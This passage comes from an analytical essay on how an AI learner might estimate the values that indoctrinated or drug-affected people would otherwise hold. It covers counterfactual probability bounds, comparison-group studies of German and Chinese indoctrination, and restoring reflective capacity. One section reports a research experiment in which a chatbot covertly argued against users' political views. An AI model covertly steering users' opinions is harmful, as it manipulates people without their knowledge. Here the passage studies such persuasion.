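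Tian and Pearl made up these numbers as an illustration. A learner could in principle combine the two kinds of data for the patient, because researchers do assign medicines at random, but it could not do so for the other three people.

### What he would have believed instead

Even if a learner were certain that the man would have lacked the belief, it would not know what he would have believed instead. Suppose 20% of comparable outsiders think people should give their savings to their church, 40% think they should give a little, and 40% think they owe it nothing. Of 100 members, 40 would have thought they should give a little. Between 10 and 40 of them are among the 70 members who now want to give their savings, because only 60 members would have thought something else. The chance that the man would have wanted to give a little is therefore between 14% and 57%, and so is the chance that he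 would have wanted to give nothing. Assuming that the sect never removes the belief doesn't narrow either range.

*Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2024) derives limits of this kind for ordered outcomes, such as degrees of agreement with a statement, and applies them to data on a job training programme, with incomes sorted into none, low and high. If training never lowers anyone's income category, 17% of the trainees with high incomes would have been in a lower category without it. But the share who would have had no income could be anything from 0 to 17%, and so could the share who would have had a low income.

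Zhang and colleagues get exact answers by also assuming that training raises people by at most one category. That assumption is false in the sect example. At least 50 of the 70 believers would have thought differently, but only 40 people would have wanted to give a little, so at least 10 believers must have moved all the way from wanting to give nothing.

In reality, there are more alternatives than this. If the 80% of outsiders who lack the belief were split equally among ten other views, no single view would have more than about an 11% chance of being the one the man would have held.

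### Choosing traits to match on

A learner looking for people like the man can see that he left school early, reads little and is wary of strangers. The sect may have caused all of this, and if it did, outsiders who share these traits are not comparable to him.

Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, illustrate the problem using an imaginary civics course that a school randomly assigns to some pupils to encourage them to vote. A researcher then compares only pupils who have little interest in politics after the course. The uninterested pupils who took it are mostly those least likely to vote anyway, often from the poorest families, while the uninterested pupils who didn't take it include many whom the course would have interested. The course could therefore seem to reduce voting even if it increased it. The error can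 be of any size and in either direction. Montgomery and colleagues found the practice in nearly half of 75 experimental studies from leading political science journals.

An invented example shows how this could mislead a learner. Suppose half of all children are curious by temperament. Outside the sect, curious children grow up to read widely and the rest do not, while inside it nobody does. Among outsiders, 10% of the curious and 60% of the others believe in giving their savings to their church, so the right comparison figure is the overall rate, 35%. If the learner compares the man only with outsiders who read little, it uses 60% instead. If 70% of members hold the belief, this error lowers the minimum chance that he would have lacked it outside the sect from 50% to 14%, so the sect, by removing the books, would have made its own teaching look more like his own view.

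The learner should therefore match on things that were fixed before the influence began. For the woman, these might include school reports and her family's circumstances when she was 12. For the prisoner, the learner could use his age, nationality and profession when he was arrested. The patient has an earlier diagnosis, an employment history and perhaps old bank statements. For the man, the learner has only his date and place of birth and facts about his parents from before they joined, which may not capture why they agreed to join when their neighbours refused.

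### Siblings and twins

A person's sibling shares much with them that a learner could never measure. *Familial confounding or measurement error?* notes that comparing identical twins is a particularly good way to control for genetic differences. A sister who never used opioids might seem to be the best evidence of what the woman would have valued if she had not used opioids.

But something made one girl start at 13 and not the other. Kristensen, Pipper and Hjelmborg (2025), in *Causal interpretation of the sibling comparison*, review findings that siblings can be a worse comparison than unrelated people when different causes acted on each sibling. If the woman was more anxious than her sister, or had an older boyfriend who sold drugs, that may explain much of the difference between them now.

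The sister has also spent 27 years with a dependent sibling, which may have made her more cautious or more devoted to her family. Kristensen and colleagues explain that when siblings affect each other, the comparison estimates what would change if they swapped places, but the learner wanted to know what the woman would value if neither of them had used opioids. Such studies also draw information only from pairs in which only one sibling was exposed, and those families may be unusual. The man's family may have no such pair, because the sect brought up all the children.

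Comparing twins who grew up apart avoids some of these problems. Oskar Stohr and Jack Yufe were identical twins, born in Trinidad in 1933 to a Catholic mother and a Jewish father. Their parents separated when the twins were six months old. Jack stayed in the Caribbean with his father, while Oskar grew up in the Sudetenland with his grandmother. According to Lichtfilm's *Oskar und Jack*, she raised him as a strict Catholic and in the spirit of National Socialism.

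Jack's life is about as good evidence as anyone could have of what Oskar would have valued in Trinidad, but it is only one life in one other place. It also doesn't settle how deeply Oskar's upbringing affected him. Lichtfilm, which made a documentary about the brothers, calls Oskar an enthusiastic member of the Hitler Youth, while The Forward's *Jewish Man Whose Identical Twin Was Raised as Nazi Dies* reports that he kept his Jewish ancestry secret and joined "out of self preservation". If he was only pretending, the twins' values may have differed much less than their lives did.

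### When nobody escaped

In a closed society, there may be nobody to compare the manipulated person with. Igelström and colleagues distinguish between a combination that happens to be missing from a study and one that cannot occur, such as a patient taking a medicine that doctors never prescribe for their condition. A larger sample can supply only the first. If every child in the man's valley grew up in the sect, surveying more people there would not help. The learner would have to survey people further away, who also differ from him in wealth, schooling and language.

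Widespread use of AI could cause the same problem. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure how much AI tools speed up experienced software developers. It recruited 57 developers and randomly assigned each of their tasks to be done with or without AI. More developers refused to take part than in its earlier study because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, though lower pay may also have put people off. Of those who took part, 30 to 50% said they were holding back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR concluded that its data probably understated the speedup, since the people and tasks that gained most were missing.

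That study was about productivity, but the difficulty would probably be worse for values. Suppose AI assistants slowly changed what their users cared about. Within a few years, the people who had never used one might be mostly the very old, the very poor and those who distrust technology. They would also have colleagues, teachers and friends who used assistants every day. METR suggests shorter experiments with better pay. These might persuade people to give up AI for a week, but that would reveal little about values formed over ten years.

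Indirect influence also biases the result downward. If 20% of outsiders would hold the sect's belief without the sect, but its radio station has raised this to 50%, the lower limit for the man drops from 71% to 29%. If the station has raised it to 70%, the same share as in the sect, the lower limit is zero. The more widely an influence spreads, the more the values it produces will look like values people would have had anyway.

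A learner could then turn to people who lived before the influence, or in places it reached later. The next section covers studies from Germany, China and medicine that used a border, a date or random assignment to define such a group.

### Comparison groups with their own indoctrination

The nearest outsiders may belong to a rival sect that forbids giving money to any church. None of them would share the man's belief, so the formula would give a 100% chance that he would have lacked it. That figure would be correct if he would otherwise have grown up in the rival sect, but the learner could not use it to infer what he would have valued if nobody had indoctrinated him.

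No upbringing is free of influence. In their recommender study, Carroll and colleagues would ideally have compared users with people who could see all available content and fully control how their preferences developed. Nobody has data on such people, so the researchers used a recommender that shows items at random. Even then, the simulated users' preferences drifted towards one region. Placing the man with a random family would be the equivalent, and it would most likely give him the majority's values.

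Any small community would look manipulative by that standard. Suppose 70% of people who grow up in a tiny but open-minded faith keep it, and 2% of comparable outsiders hold it. The chance that a believer raised in the faith would have lacked it with a different upbringing is at least 97%, although nobody manipulated them. The probability of necessity measures how much a belief depends on an upbringing, and that dependence can be as strong after a loving upbringing as after a coercive one.

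Researchers can use several comparison groups and see which conclusions hold for all of them. If 20% of the neighbours' sons, 25% of people from a liberal church and 5% of people from a secular city think they should give away their savings, the probability that the man would have lacked this belief without the manipulation is at least 71%, 64% and 93% respectively. He would therefore probably have lacked it whichever group is used. Estimates of what he would have believed instead would differ much more between the groups, and choosing a group requires judging which upbringing leaves a child freest to think.

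### A person is not an average of other people

If a learner told the man that people like him usually keep their savings, he could object, partly on statistical grounds, that he differs from them. Tian and Pearl describe a Mr B, who has never taken the painkiller from the earlier example, has survived his illness and wonders how dangerous it would be to start. The death rate is 0.2% among people who chose the drug and 1.6% among people assigned to it, but neither rate applies to Mr B, because his survival without the drug makes him unlike a random member of either group. The data only narrow his risk to between 0.2% and 3.1%. Similarly, the man's history makes him different from any group a learner could put together.

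Averaging the values of a comparison group can produce a value that nobody in it holds. If half the group would give everything to a church and half would give nothing, the average is to give half, which no one wants. A learner can avoid this mistake by keeping the full distribution of views. But if it then served whichever view was most common, it would replace the values of anyone whose views were unusual.

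A defender of comparison groups can answer that the learner has to start from some expectation, known as a prior, and that an informed prior is better than an uninformed one. If the learner ignored other people, it would have to treat every possible value as equally likely or assume that the sect had changed nothing. Both assumptions are also guesses about the man, based on less evidence.

The prior can also be updated with evidence about him in particular. If 20% of outsiders hold the belief and the sect never removes it, there is a 29% chance that he would have held it anyway. If he now endorses the belief after careful thought, the endorsement rates of 80% and 30% from the earlier illustration would raise that chance to about 52%.

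This is a good defence of using other people's values as evidence, but a weaker defence of acting on them. A court that applies group figures to one patient is deciding who should pay for a past harm. A learner that blocked the man's gift would be directing his life by values he doesn't have, because he might once have had them. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* raises a related objection to the proposals for recommenders. Some people welcome how a system has changed their tastes, and an estimate of earlier tastes can't show whether a particular person does.

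The objection is less serious for the patient, who feels changed but can't say how. A learner could tell the patient that people with the same illness who took other drugs often enjoy quiet evenings and dislike betting, and ask whether any of that sounds familiar. The patient may recognise some of it and reject the rest.

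## What comparisons of influenced and uninfluenced groups have found

Studies that use a border, a date or a random draw to find a comparison group give averages for groups. Most concern political opinions or personality traits, which are easier to measure than values.

### East and West Germans after reunification

From 1949 to 1990, East Germany had a communist government and West Germany did not. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2006), in *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, treat this as an experiment, arguing that Germany split for reasons unrelated to what Germans thought. They used household survey answers from 1997 and 2002 about who should be responsible for people's financial security when they are unemployed, ill, old, in need of care or raising a family. About 11,400 sets of answers came from West Germans and 7,000 from East Germans.

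In 1997, East Germans were 14.5 to 17 percentage points more likely than otherwise similar West Germans to say that the state should be responsible. The gap was larger for people who had lived under communism longer. Depending on the question, it was 3 to 11 points among those born after 1975, who had lived under communism only as children and young teenagers, and 21 to 49 points among those born in 1930 or earlier. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln attribute about a quarter of the overall difference to self-interest, because the poorer eastern states receive money from the rest of the country.

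The gap between East and West Germans narrowed by 2 to 7 points between 1997 and 2002, mostly because individual East Germans changed their minds. At that rate it would have disappeared 20 to 40 years after reunification. That estimate now looks too optimistic for most of the questions. When the survey repeated them in 2017, East Germans still favoured the state more, and their individual views had hardly moved closer to western opinion since 2002. On some questions, people born in the 1990s to East German parents also favoured the state more, although they had never lived under communism.

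In *The Separation and Reunification of Germany*, Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020) object that the two populations already differed before Germany was divided. The Allies drew the border along old state and provincial boundaries. In 1925, blue-collar workers made up about 36% of the workforce in the future West and 47% in the future East. In the December 1924 election, the Communist Party won 5% of the vote in the West and nearly 10% in the East. About a fifth of East Germans also moved west before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and people who disliked state control were probably more likely to go.

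An invented example shows how much such migration could matter. Suppose half of East Germans supported a strong state and half opposed it, a fifth of the population left, and three quarters of those who left were opponents. Supporters would then make up 56% of those who stayed, even though nobody had changed their mind.

Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln reply that if the gap came only from who had left, individual East Germans would not have moved towards western opinion after 1990. This is a good answer to the claim that migration explains the whole gap, but migration could still explain part of it. The larger gap among older people doesn't rule this out, because only they were old enough to choose to leave before 1961. So 14.5 to 17 points is probably too high an estimate of communism's effect.

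### Children schooled under the Nazis

Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, used surveys from 1996 and 2006 to compare Germans by date of birth. They counted respondents as committed anti-Semites if they strongly agreed with three statements: that Jews have too much influence in the world, that they are partly responsible for their own persecution, and that they exploit their status as victims for financial gain.

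About 10% of people born in the 1930s met this definition, compared with 3.6% of everyone else. After adjusting for education and other characteristics, Voigtländer and Voth estimated the difference at 5.8 percentage points. Among people born before 1950, it was 3.9 points, so old age explains at most part of it. The oldest people in the 1930s group were 15 when the regime fell, and the difference was still there more than 50 years later.

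The main weakness is that no German child of that age escaped the influence, because school and the Hitler Youth were compulsory. The same children also lived through bombing, defeat and occupation. Voigtländer and Voth attribute the effect to schools and youth organisations largely by elimination. The effect was no stronger in towns with more radios, cinema seats or party members per head, which leaves the influences that were the same everywhere.

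Deaths can also distort the comparison. Men born in the 1920s went through Nazi schooling too, but were not unusually likely to be committed anti-Semites. Voigtländer and Voth suggest that many of the most fanatical had volunteered for the Waffen-SS, which had very high casualties. In places with more anti-Semitic activity, fewer men of that age survived to answer the survey. If this explanation is right, comparing only survivors understates the indoctrination's effect.

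The same teaching had a larger effect in places where anti-Semitic parties had once won more votes. Voigtländer and Voth looked up how each district had voted between 1890 and 1912, when several parties campaigned mainly against Jews. Their estimates imply that growing up under the Nazis raised the share of committed anti-Semites by about 4 points where those parties had won no votes, and by about 8 points where they had averaged 10%. This suggests choosing comparisons for the man from the sect by what the parents believed. His parents presumably agreed with the sect's teaching, so a study of children whose parents quietly disagreed with their teachers would probably understate how much the sect's teaching affected him.

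### A new textbook in China

Both German studies compare people whose lives differed in many ways besides what they were taught. *Curriculum and Ideology* (Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, 2017) compares groups that were more alike. Between 2004 and 2010, Chinese provinces introduced a new high school politics textbook, which the government openly intended to shape students' views. Each province gave the new book first to students entering high school in a particular year, so those who had entered a year earlier kept the old one.

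If one province switched to the new textbook in 2007 and another in 2008, the researchers can take the difference in opinion between students who entered in 2006 and 2007 in the first province, then subtract the same difference in the second, where both groups used the old book. This removes lasting differences between the provinces and any change that affected the whole country at once.

Cantoni and colleagues surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University. Students who had used the new book trusted officials more, thought bribery less common, saw China as more democratic and were more sceptical of free markets and unrestrained democracy. The book had no clear effect on students' sense of national identity, and their attitudes to protecting the environment moved in the opposite direction to what the government wanted. Students who had used it were less likely to invest in stocks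 and bonds, but about as politically active as the others.

Students might have been repeating what they had learned for examinations rather than giving their own views. Cantoni and colleagues worded the questions to avoid this and found that the pattern of answers did not fit this explanation. The survey does not show how long the effects last, because the students were still at university. Students at one of China's most selective universities may also respond to a textbook differently from other people.

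Some of these changes concern facts more than values. A student who thinks bribery is rare may care about honest government as much as one who thinks it is common. The old textbook came from the same government, so the comparison measures only the effect of switching to the new one.

### What families pass on

Researchers use twin studies to try to separate the effects of upbringing from those of genes. Identical twins share all their genes, fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people, and both kinds usually grow up in one home. If identical twins are more alike than fraternal twins, researchers attribute the extra similarity to genes and much of the remaining similarity to the shared home.

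In 2005, Laura Koenig, Matt McGue and colleagues asked 273 pairs of male twins in their early thirties how religious they were now and how religious they had been while growing up. For current religiousness, the correlation was 0.62 between identical twins and 0.42 between fraternal twins. Doubling the difference gives an estimate of the share of the variation that comes from genes, which is 40%. Subtracting this from 0.62 leaves 22% for the shared home. In the researchers' fuller model, the home's estimated share fell from 56% in adolescence to 18% in adulthood, while the share due to genes rose from 12% to 44%. The adolescent figures depend on the men's memories, which are a source of error here as they were in the memory experiments.

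In 2009, Peter Hatemi and colleagues reported a similar pattern for political attitudes, with genetic differences appearing only at about the age when people leave home. But in 2021, Emily Willoughby and colleagues studied 394 adoptive and biological families whose children were over 30, and found that parents still influenced most of the political attitudes measured in ways that genes could not explain.

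These percentages describe differences among the families in a study, few if any of which would have belonged to closed sects, so they do not show that the sect accounts for only 18% of the man's faith. If every family in a study fed its children well, food would explain almost none of the differences in height, yet a starved child would still be short. Parental influence may also fade because people leave home and meet others who think differently, which the man has never done.

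Drawing on twin research, Brian D'Onofrio, Lindon Eaves and colleagues concluded in 1999 that which religion people belong to depends mainly on culture and upbringing, while genes have a moderate effect on religious attitudes and practice. A learner might therefore suspect that the man would have been fairly devout elsewhere too, but in a different church.

### Personality before and after a drug

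In drug trials, unlike in the German studies, researchers can measure people before the influence begins. In 2011, Katherine MacLean, Matthew Johnson and Roland Griffiths reported on 52 volunteers who had taken a high dose of psilocybin, the active substance in magic mushrooms. Those who had a mystical experience scored higher afterwards on openness, a trait that covers imagination, love of art and tolerance of other people's values, and the increase was still present more than a year later. However, the result depends on comparing people with their earlier selves, and people who volunteer to take psilocybin may be unusually ready to change.

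In 2009, Tony Tang and colleagues reported a trial in which 240 people with depression received the antidepressant paroxetine, a placebo or cognitive therapy. Patients on paroxetine became much less neurotic and more outgoing than patients on the placebo whose depression had improved by the same amount. This suggests that the drug changed patients' personalities as well as lifting their mood.

Later evidence gives less support to the idea that psilocybin has a distinctive effect on personality. Brandon Weiss and colleagues analysed personality in a trial that randomly assigned people with depression to psilocybin or to escitalopram, another antidepressant. Neuroticism fell in both groups, with no convincing difference between them. The trial had no untreated group, so some of the change may have come from recovery, therapy or the expectation of getting better.

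For the patient who began gambling after taking a drug, trials like these could show which traits the drug tends to change and in which direction, but not how much this patient had changed. Subtracting the average change from the patient's present scores would recover the earlier scores only if the drug had affected everyone equally. Even then, personality scores would not establish what the patient had valued, because two equally cautious people can care about quite different things.

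### A chatbot that argued covertly

Researchers can also randomly assign people to be influenced by AI. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot for 3,160 American voters to use. After four weeks of ordinary use, some participants got a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The others kept the ordinary version, and at the end some of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

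Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. If the question had been on a ballot, the open conversation would have shifted an estimated 21% of votes and the covert argument 1%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The covert version mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to it never saw a mention. Low exposure doesn't fully explain the small effect, since the estimate was still only 0.068 standard deviations among people who received the argument because of their assignment. A passing remark in a conversation about something else seems to have much less effect than a sustained argument.

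Timing may account for some of the contrast, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards. In a side experiment, they paid people to discuss social media and had the chatbot present it favourably. That effect was 0.17 standard deviations at first and 0.10 three weeks later. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with an AI made people less confident of their political views, with effects that lasted up to 21 days. It reports no evidence that such conversations could make people more confident.

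Velez and colleagues chose a policy on which few Americans have firm opinions, and they expect smaller effects on more divisive issues. They also kept the chatbot restrained. Eight weeks is short compared with the years people may spend with an assistant, though the weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect was growing. The sect's methods had little in common with the covert chatbot's, since everyone the man trusted argued for the faith openly, every day, and nobody argued against it.

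### What an average shift implies for one person

The table applies the limits from the previous section to these results to give the chance that an individual who holds a view would have lacked it without the influence. The calculations assume that the groups are comparable, which is less sound for the German studies. The last three rows also assume that half of people would hold the view without the influence.

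| Influence | Hold the view without it | Hold the view with it | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood under the Nazis (committed anti-Semitism) | 3.6% | 9.4% | 62% | 100% |
| Life in East Germany (state responsibility) | 50% | 66% | 24% | 76% |
| One open conversation with a chatbot | 50% | 71% | 30% | 70% |
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 50% | 51% | 2% | 98% |

The Nazi upbringing shifted a smaller share of people than the open conversation did, but a learner could more confidently attribute an individual's view to the upbringing because committed anti-Semitism was rare among other Germans. The range in the last row covers almost every possibility because the covert chatbot might have persuaded one person in a hundred and had no effect on the rest, or persuaded about half and dissuaded nearly as many. If it dissuaded no one, there would be a 2% chance that it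 had persuaded any given person who held the view.

### Predicting one person's wishes

Medical researchers have directly tested how well people can predict what a particular person wants. They describe an imaginary illness to a patient, ask which treatments the patient would accept, and have a relative guess the answers. In 2006, David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler combined 16 such studies, covering 2,595 pairs of patients and decision-makers, most of them relatives. The decision-makers guessed correctly 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them for the role or had already discussed treatment with them.

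Someone could be this accurate without knowing the patient. If 70% of patients would accept a treatment, a stranger who always guessed "yes" would be right 70% of the time. Annette Rid and Wendler have proposed making such guesses systematically with a patient preference predictor, which would use a large survey to estimate what people similar to the patient would choose. In an early test, a simple rule based on what most people want predicted patients' choices about as accurately as relatives did.

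In 2024, Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version, a language model trained on material the person had produced, such as emails, social media posts and earlier treatment decisions. This could help the patient with the gambling problem a good deal if emails from before the drug survived, because they would provide a partial baseline. For the man from the sect, the model would be trained on a lifetime of writing inside the sect. It might predict very well what he would say today, but a learner could get the same information by asking him.

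A predictor built from data on the sons of his parents' neighbours would avoid this problem. Researchers could test it on other neighbours' sons, and it might do well, but nobody could check its predictions about him.

### How far this narrows the answer for the man from the sect

The German studies are the closest to his case because they concern teaching that began in childhood and opinions held decades later. They are strong evidence that an upbringing like his has some lasting effect. But the people studied had spent years under a different system after the teaching stopped, while he still lives among his teachers. The sect's present influence on him could easily be stronger than those estimates suggest.

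They also don't show how many of the sect's beliefs he would keep if he left. Nine in ten Germans born in the 1930s were not committed anti-Semites when surveyed. Some had probably believed what they learned at school and later given it up, and others may never have believed it. Nobody asked them in 1944, so the surveys can't separate the two groups.

A learner can be most confident about whatever is peculiar to the sect. Almost nobody outside it would want to give their savings to it, so the man almost certainly would not have wanted to if he had grown up elsewhere. The evidence about his wider values, such as how much religion or generosity matters to him, is much weaker, because many outsiders share them and part of his devotion may come from temperament. None of these studies gives a learner good grounds for deciding whether he would otherwise have given the money to a parish church,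 left it to his children or spent it on himself.

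## Restoring the ability to reflect

A learner could help the man from the sect examine why he wants to give away his savings, and then let him decide, instead of guessing what he would otherwise have done with them. This requires no baseline or comparison group, but it does require a clear idea of what people need in order to examine their own values, and a way of helping him that doesn't push him towards the learner's views.

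### What people need in order to reflect

Doctors have to decide whether a patient is able to refuse treatment. In the United States they usually look for four abilities, which Harcarik, Kim and Millum (2024), in *The ability to value*, describe:

- Understanding: the patient grasps the relevant information.
- Appreciation: the patient can apply it to their own situation.
- Reasoning: the patient can use it to compare the options.
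- Expressing a choice: the patient can tell others what they have decided.

The patient who gambles might understand that the drug can cause gambling but not appreciate that it may be causing their own.

Harcarik and colleagues think a patient can have all four abilities and still be unable to decide. For example, someone with severe depression may understand everything the doctor explains, and refuse treatment only because they do not care whether they live or die. So they add an ability to value, which has four parts: having values, being able to call on them, reasoning with them and acting on the result. A terror of needles can stop someone from calling on their values. A man with schizophrenia had trouble reasoning with his values. He agreed to a pacemaker when a reassuring senior cardiologist spoke to him, then repeatedly refused it over two days when a younger doctor tried to take him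 to the operating room. People with addictions may decide not to use a drug and then fail to act on the decision.

These abilities are enough for deciding about an operation, because a patient can do that without questioning their values. Reflective capacity, the ability to understand, question and revise one's own values, demands more. Someone who is going to examine a creed or a craving also needs:

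- Knowledge of how they came to have it, including what other people did to bring it about.
- Live alternatives, meaning other ways of life that they can seriously imagine and could actually take up.
- Safety to dissent, so that doubting aloud does not cost them their home, income or family.
- Time for strong feelings to pass. The bioethicist Jodi Halpern describes a woman who refused dialysis after her husband said he was leaving her. Halpern argues that an unrelenting emotion can fix a belief so firmly that no evidence will shift it.

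Most of these depend on a person's surroundings. The man from the sect could be cleverer than anyone who tries to help him and still be unable to examine his faith, because everyone he loves would leave him if he did.

### What restoration would involve for the four people

The patient probably needs the least help. They were already an adult who could reflect before the treatment began, and may never have lost much of that ability. A doctor could lower the dose or change the drug, and wait for the urge to gamble to fade. Someone could then go through old bank statements with the patient and ask what they think of the years when they felt that urge.

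The prisoner also had the ability to reflect before his capture. To regain that ability, he needs sleep, somewhere to live that his captors don't control, and the company of people who want nothing from him. A helper could give him other prisoners' accounts of the captors' methods, and introduce him to some prisoners who kept the creed and some who gave it up. Lifton's interviewees often took about a year to settle after their release, so the prisoner would do well to wait at least that long before making any large gift.

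The woman first needs a steady dose of a longer-acting opioid, so that she is neither high nor in withdrawal when she thinks about her life. She may also need treatment for depression, some money, and friends who do not use drugs. This would restore only part of her ability to reflect, because she has never been an adult without opioids. At 12 she could ask herself whether she had been unkind to her sister, but not what kind of work or marriage she wanted.

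The man from the sect may never have had the ability to reflect, at least on his faith, so there may be nothing to restore. Wieland's *The Abnegated Self* describes people who never develop a self of their own because others have dominated them, including children in isolated communities who see no other way for people to treat each other. They can tell a coherent story about their lives and approve of their own desires, but both the story and the approval come from someone else.

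That description may be too bleak for him. If he runs a workshop well and quarrels with his brother about prices, he can already weigh reasons and disagree with people. A helper could build on this by starting with choices the sect does not care about and making sure he has some money of his own and a place to stay. Later he could meet former members who still believe, others who do not, and outsiders who practise a different religion thoughtfully. The result would be a new ability, so nobody could check it against how he used to think.

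### Whether heroin users can consent to heroin

The woman's treatment may begin with opioids, and she would have to agree to take them before she could reflect properly. Bioethicists have debated an extreme version of this problem in trials that offer free heroin to long-term users who have not responded to other treatments. The philosopher Louis Charland argued that researchers should not presume these users can consent, because heroin addiction involves losing the ability to resist the desire for heroin, so their agreement to take it would not be free.

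Foddy and Savulescu reply that users can and do say no. Many stop without help, often because of money, fear of arrest or concern for their children. The voucher trials support this reply, since modest rewards led many patients to give up doses.

In *Heroin Addiction and Voluntary Choice*, Henden agrees that users can resist but still accepts Charland's conclusion. On his account, a choice is involuntary if the person makes it because they believe they have no other acceptable option. Someone who hands over their wallet at gunpoint does so involuntarily, even if the robbery later turns out to be a prank. A heroin user who hears about the trial can join it, keep buying heroin on the street, or stop. If she finds life on the street unbearable and is convinced she could never stop, the trial is the only acceptable option she believes she has.

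Many users in these trials had reason to feel this way. Of the 27 people given heroin in a Geneva trial, 22 had severe depression, 25 had severe anxiety and 18 had attempted suicide. Depression makes people less confident in what they can do, and it is hard to form a plan to stop if you are certain the plan will fail. Henden also notes that only a third of the people offered a place in Swiss trials took it. He uses this to show that users do not find the offer very attractive, but it counts against Charland's claim that they cannot refuse it, too.

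Henden's account is more useful to a helper than Charland's, because people's beliefs about their options can change. A few weeks of success with a smaller goal might convince the woman that she could stop, and a safe place to live would give her another acceptable option. But the users who are most able to consent to heroin, or could become able to, are also the most likely to manage without it, which Henden calls a paradox.

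A helper therefore should not wait for the woman to reflect perfectly before offering her anything. A low standard of consent is easier to justify for a step that she can reverse and that leaves her better able to decide about the next one. Charland did not want to ban the trials, and if they turned out to have large benefits and low risks, he was willing to consider either a lower standard of competence or consent from someone acting on the user's behalf.

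### The argument for restoration

The case for restoring reflective capacity instead of guessing at lost values has three premises:

1. We can describe reflective capacity without favouring any particular values.
2. A helper can restore or build it without steering the person towards particular values.
3. The decisions a person makes with this capacity deserve authority, whatever they turn out to be.

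If these premises hold, a learner can help manipulated people without knowing what they used to value or would have valued. If premise 1 is false, the learner will count people as able to reflect only when they share its values. If premise 2 is false, restoration is another form of manipulation. If premise 3 is false, the learner has no reason to act on the outcome.

### Reasoning well from values that came with an illness

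Anorexia is a hard case for premise 1. The psychiatrist Jacinta Tan and her colleagues Tony Hope and Anne Stewart interviewed young women with the illness and gave them a standard test of the four abilities. Patients like these often pass. They know that starvation can kill and that this applies to them, and they can explain why they refuse food. But the interviews suggested that the women's values had changed. *Deep Brain Stimulation in Anorexia Nervosa* gives the example of patients for whom being thin matters more than life. Some also come to see the illness as part of who they are, so that recovery would mean losing themselves.

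If assessors ignore where these values came from, they will find that some patients have the capacity to refuse food and die for a goal that came from their illness. If they count the values as "pathological", the test is no longer neutral. *A lived experience response to the proposed diagnosis of terminal anorexia nervosa* raises the objection that such judgments can be circular, since assessors may presume that a patient lacks capacity just because she has anorexia, and ignore her reasons.

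Assessors seem to differ over how much a patient's values matter to capacity. Takimoto (2022), in *Key components of the mental capacity assessment of patients with anorexia nervosa*, gave 223 doctors in three countries a description of a patient who refuses treatment. In Japan, 23% thought that patients with anorexia lack the capacity to decide, compared with 32% in the United Kingdom and 35% in the United States. Doctors who thought so put significantly more emphasis on patients' disordered values. Part of their disagreement with other doctors may therefore be about what counts as capacity rather than what the patient can do.

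Anorexia does not always remove capacity. *Eating disorders and palliative care specialists require definitional consensus and clinical guidance* cites a study by Elzakkers and colleagues of 70 women with anorexia, in which clinicians judged that 46 had full capacity and 24 had diminished capacity.

Harcarik and colleagues try to keep the test neutral by looking at how patients use their values. Many patients with anorexia want to be thin and also want to live, and cannot settle on either. One patient in an earlier study wanted to eat the melon her mother had brought to the hospital, but her hands shook and she could not. She had decided to eat, so a doctor can see that something is wrong without judging whether thinness is worth having. Some people feel that a healthy limb is not part of them and want a surgeon to remove it. If such a person can compare life with and without the limb and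 act on the result, Harcarik and colleagues find no impairment in their ability to value, however strange the wish.

This works for patients who are in conflict, but not for one who has no conflict left and calmly prefers thinness to life. She has values, calls on them, reasons with them and acts on them, much as the prisoner does with his creed. The additional conditions for reflective capacity would help a little, because we could ask whether she knows how starvation affects thinking and whether she can imagine a life in which food is unimportant. But she might meet those conditions too.

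The conditions are also not perfectly neutral. A man who believes that obedience to God is the highest good may regard questioning his faith as a sin, and helpers who want him to be able to question it are taking sides. They can reply that they only want him to have the ability and that he need not use it. A monk who has considered leaving and chosen obedience is still obedient. But faith chosen from several possibilities differs from faith that never seemed optional, and some believers value the second kind more. Premise 1 is therefore only partly true. The conditions are compatible with many religions and ways of life, but they favour being able to choose among them.

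### Mistaking agreement for the true self

A helper who tries to be neutral may still steer the prisoner by deciding when to stop. A helper who dislikes the prisoner's creed will be inclined to think the prisoner has recovered once he rejects it, and needs more time if he defends it.

Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found a general tendency of this kind in experiments where people read about someone whose behaviour had changed and judged whether the new behaviour reflected the person's true self. Participants were more likely to think it did when the change was for the better than when it was for the worse. Their own moral views affected their judgments. For example, when a man is attracted to other men but believes that this is wrong, liberals are more likely to attribute the attraction to his true self, while conservatives are more likely to attribute the belief.

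Lee and Feldman, in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated two of the experiments with 803 Americans. The preference for good changes appeared again but was smaller. Whether the change was good or bad accounted for about 20% of the relevant variation in answers, compared with 39% in the original study. The effect of people's political views rose from 4% to 35%.

In *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, Knobe (2024) imagines Sandra, who, like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, craves heroin and wishes she didn't. Most people think the craving is not part of her true self. If Sandra instead feels an aversion to heroin and wishes she could lose it to fit in with friends who use it, people tend to think the aversion is part of her true self, even though she rejects it. Knobe concludes that people are judging which desire is good, and that Sandra's own view of her desires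 has little influence on their judgment.

These studies show that a helper's feeling of having reached the real person is poor evidence of having done so, because the helper would have the same feeling whenever the person came to agree with the helper. The studies concern what observers think, so they do not show that there is no true self or that the woman's craving is as much hers as her wish to stop.

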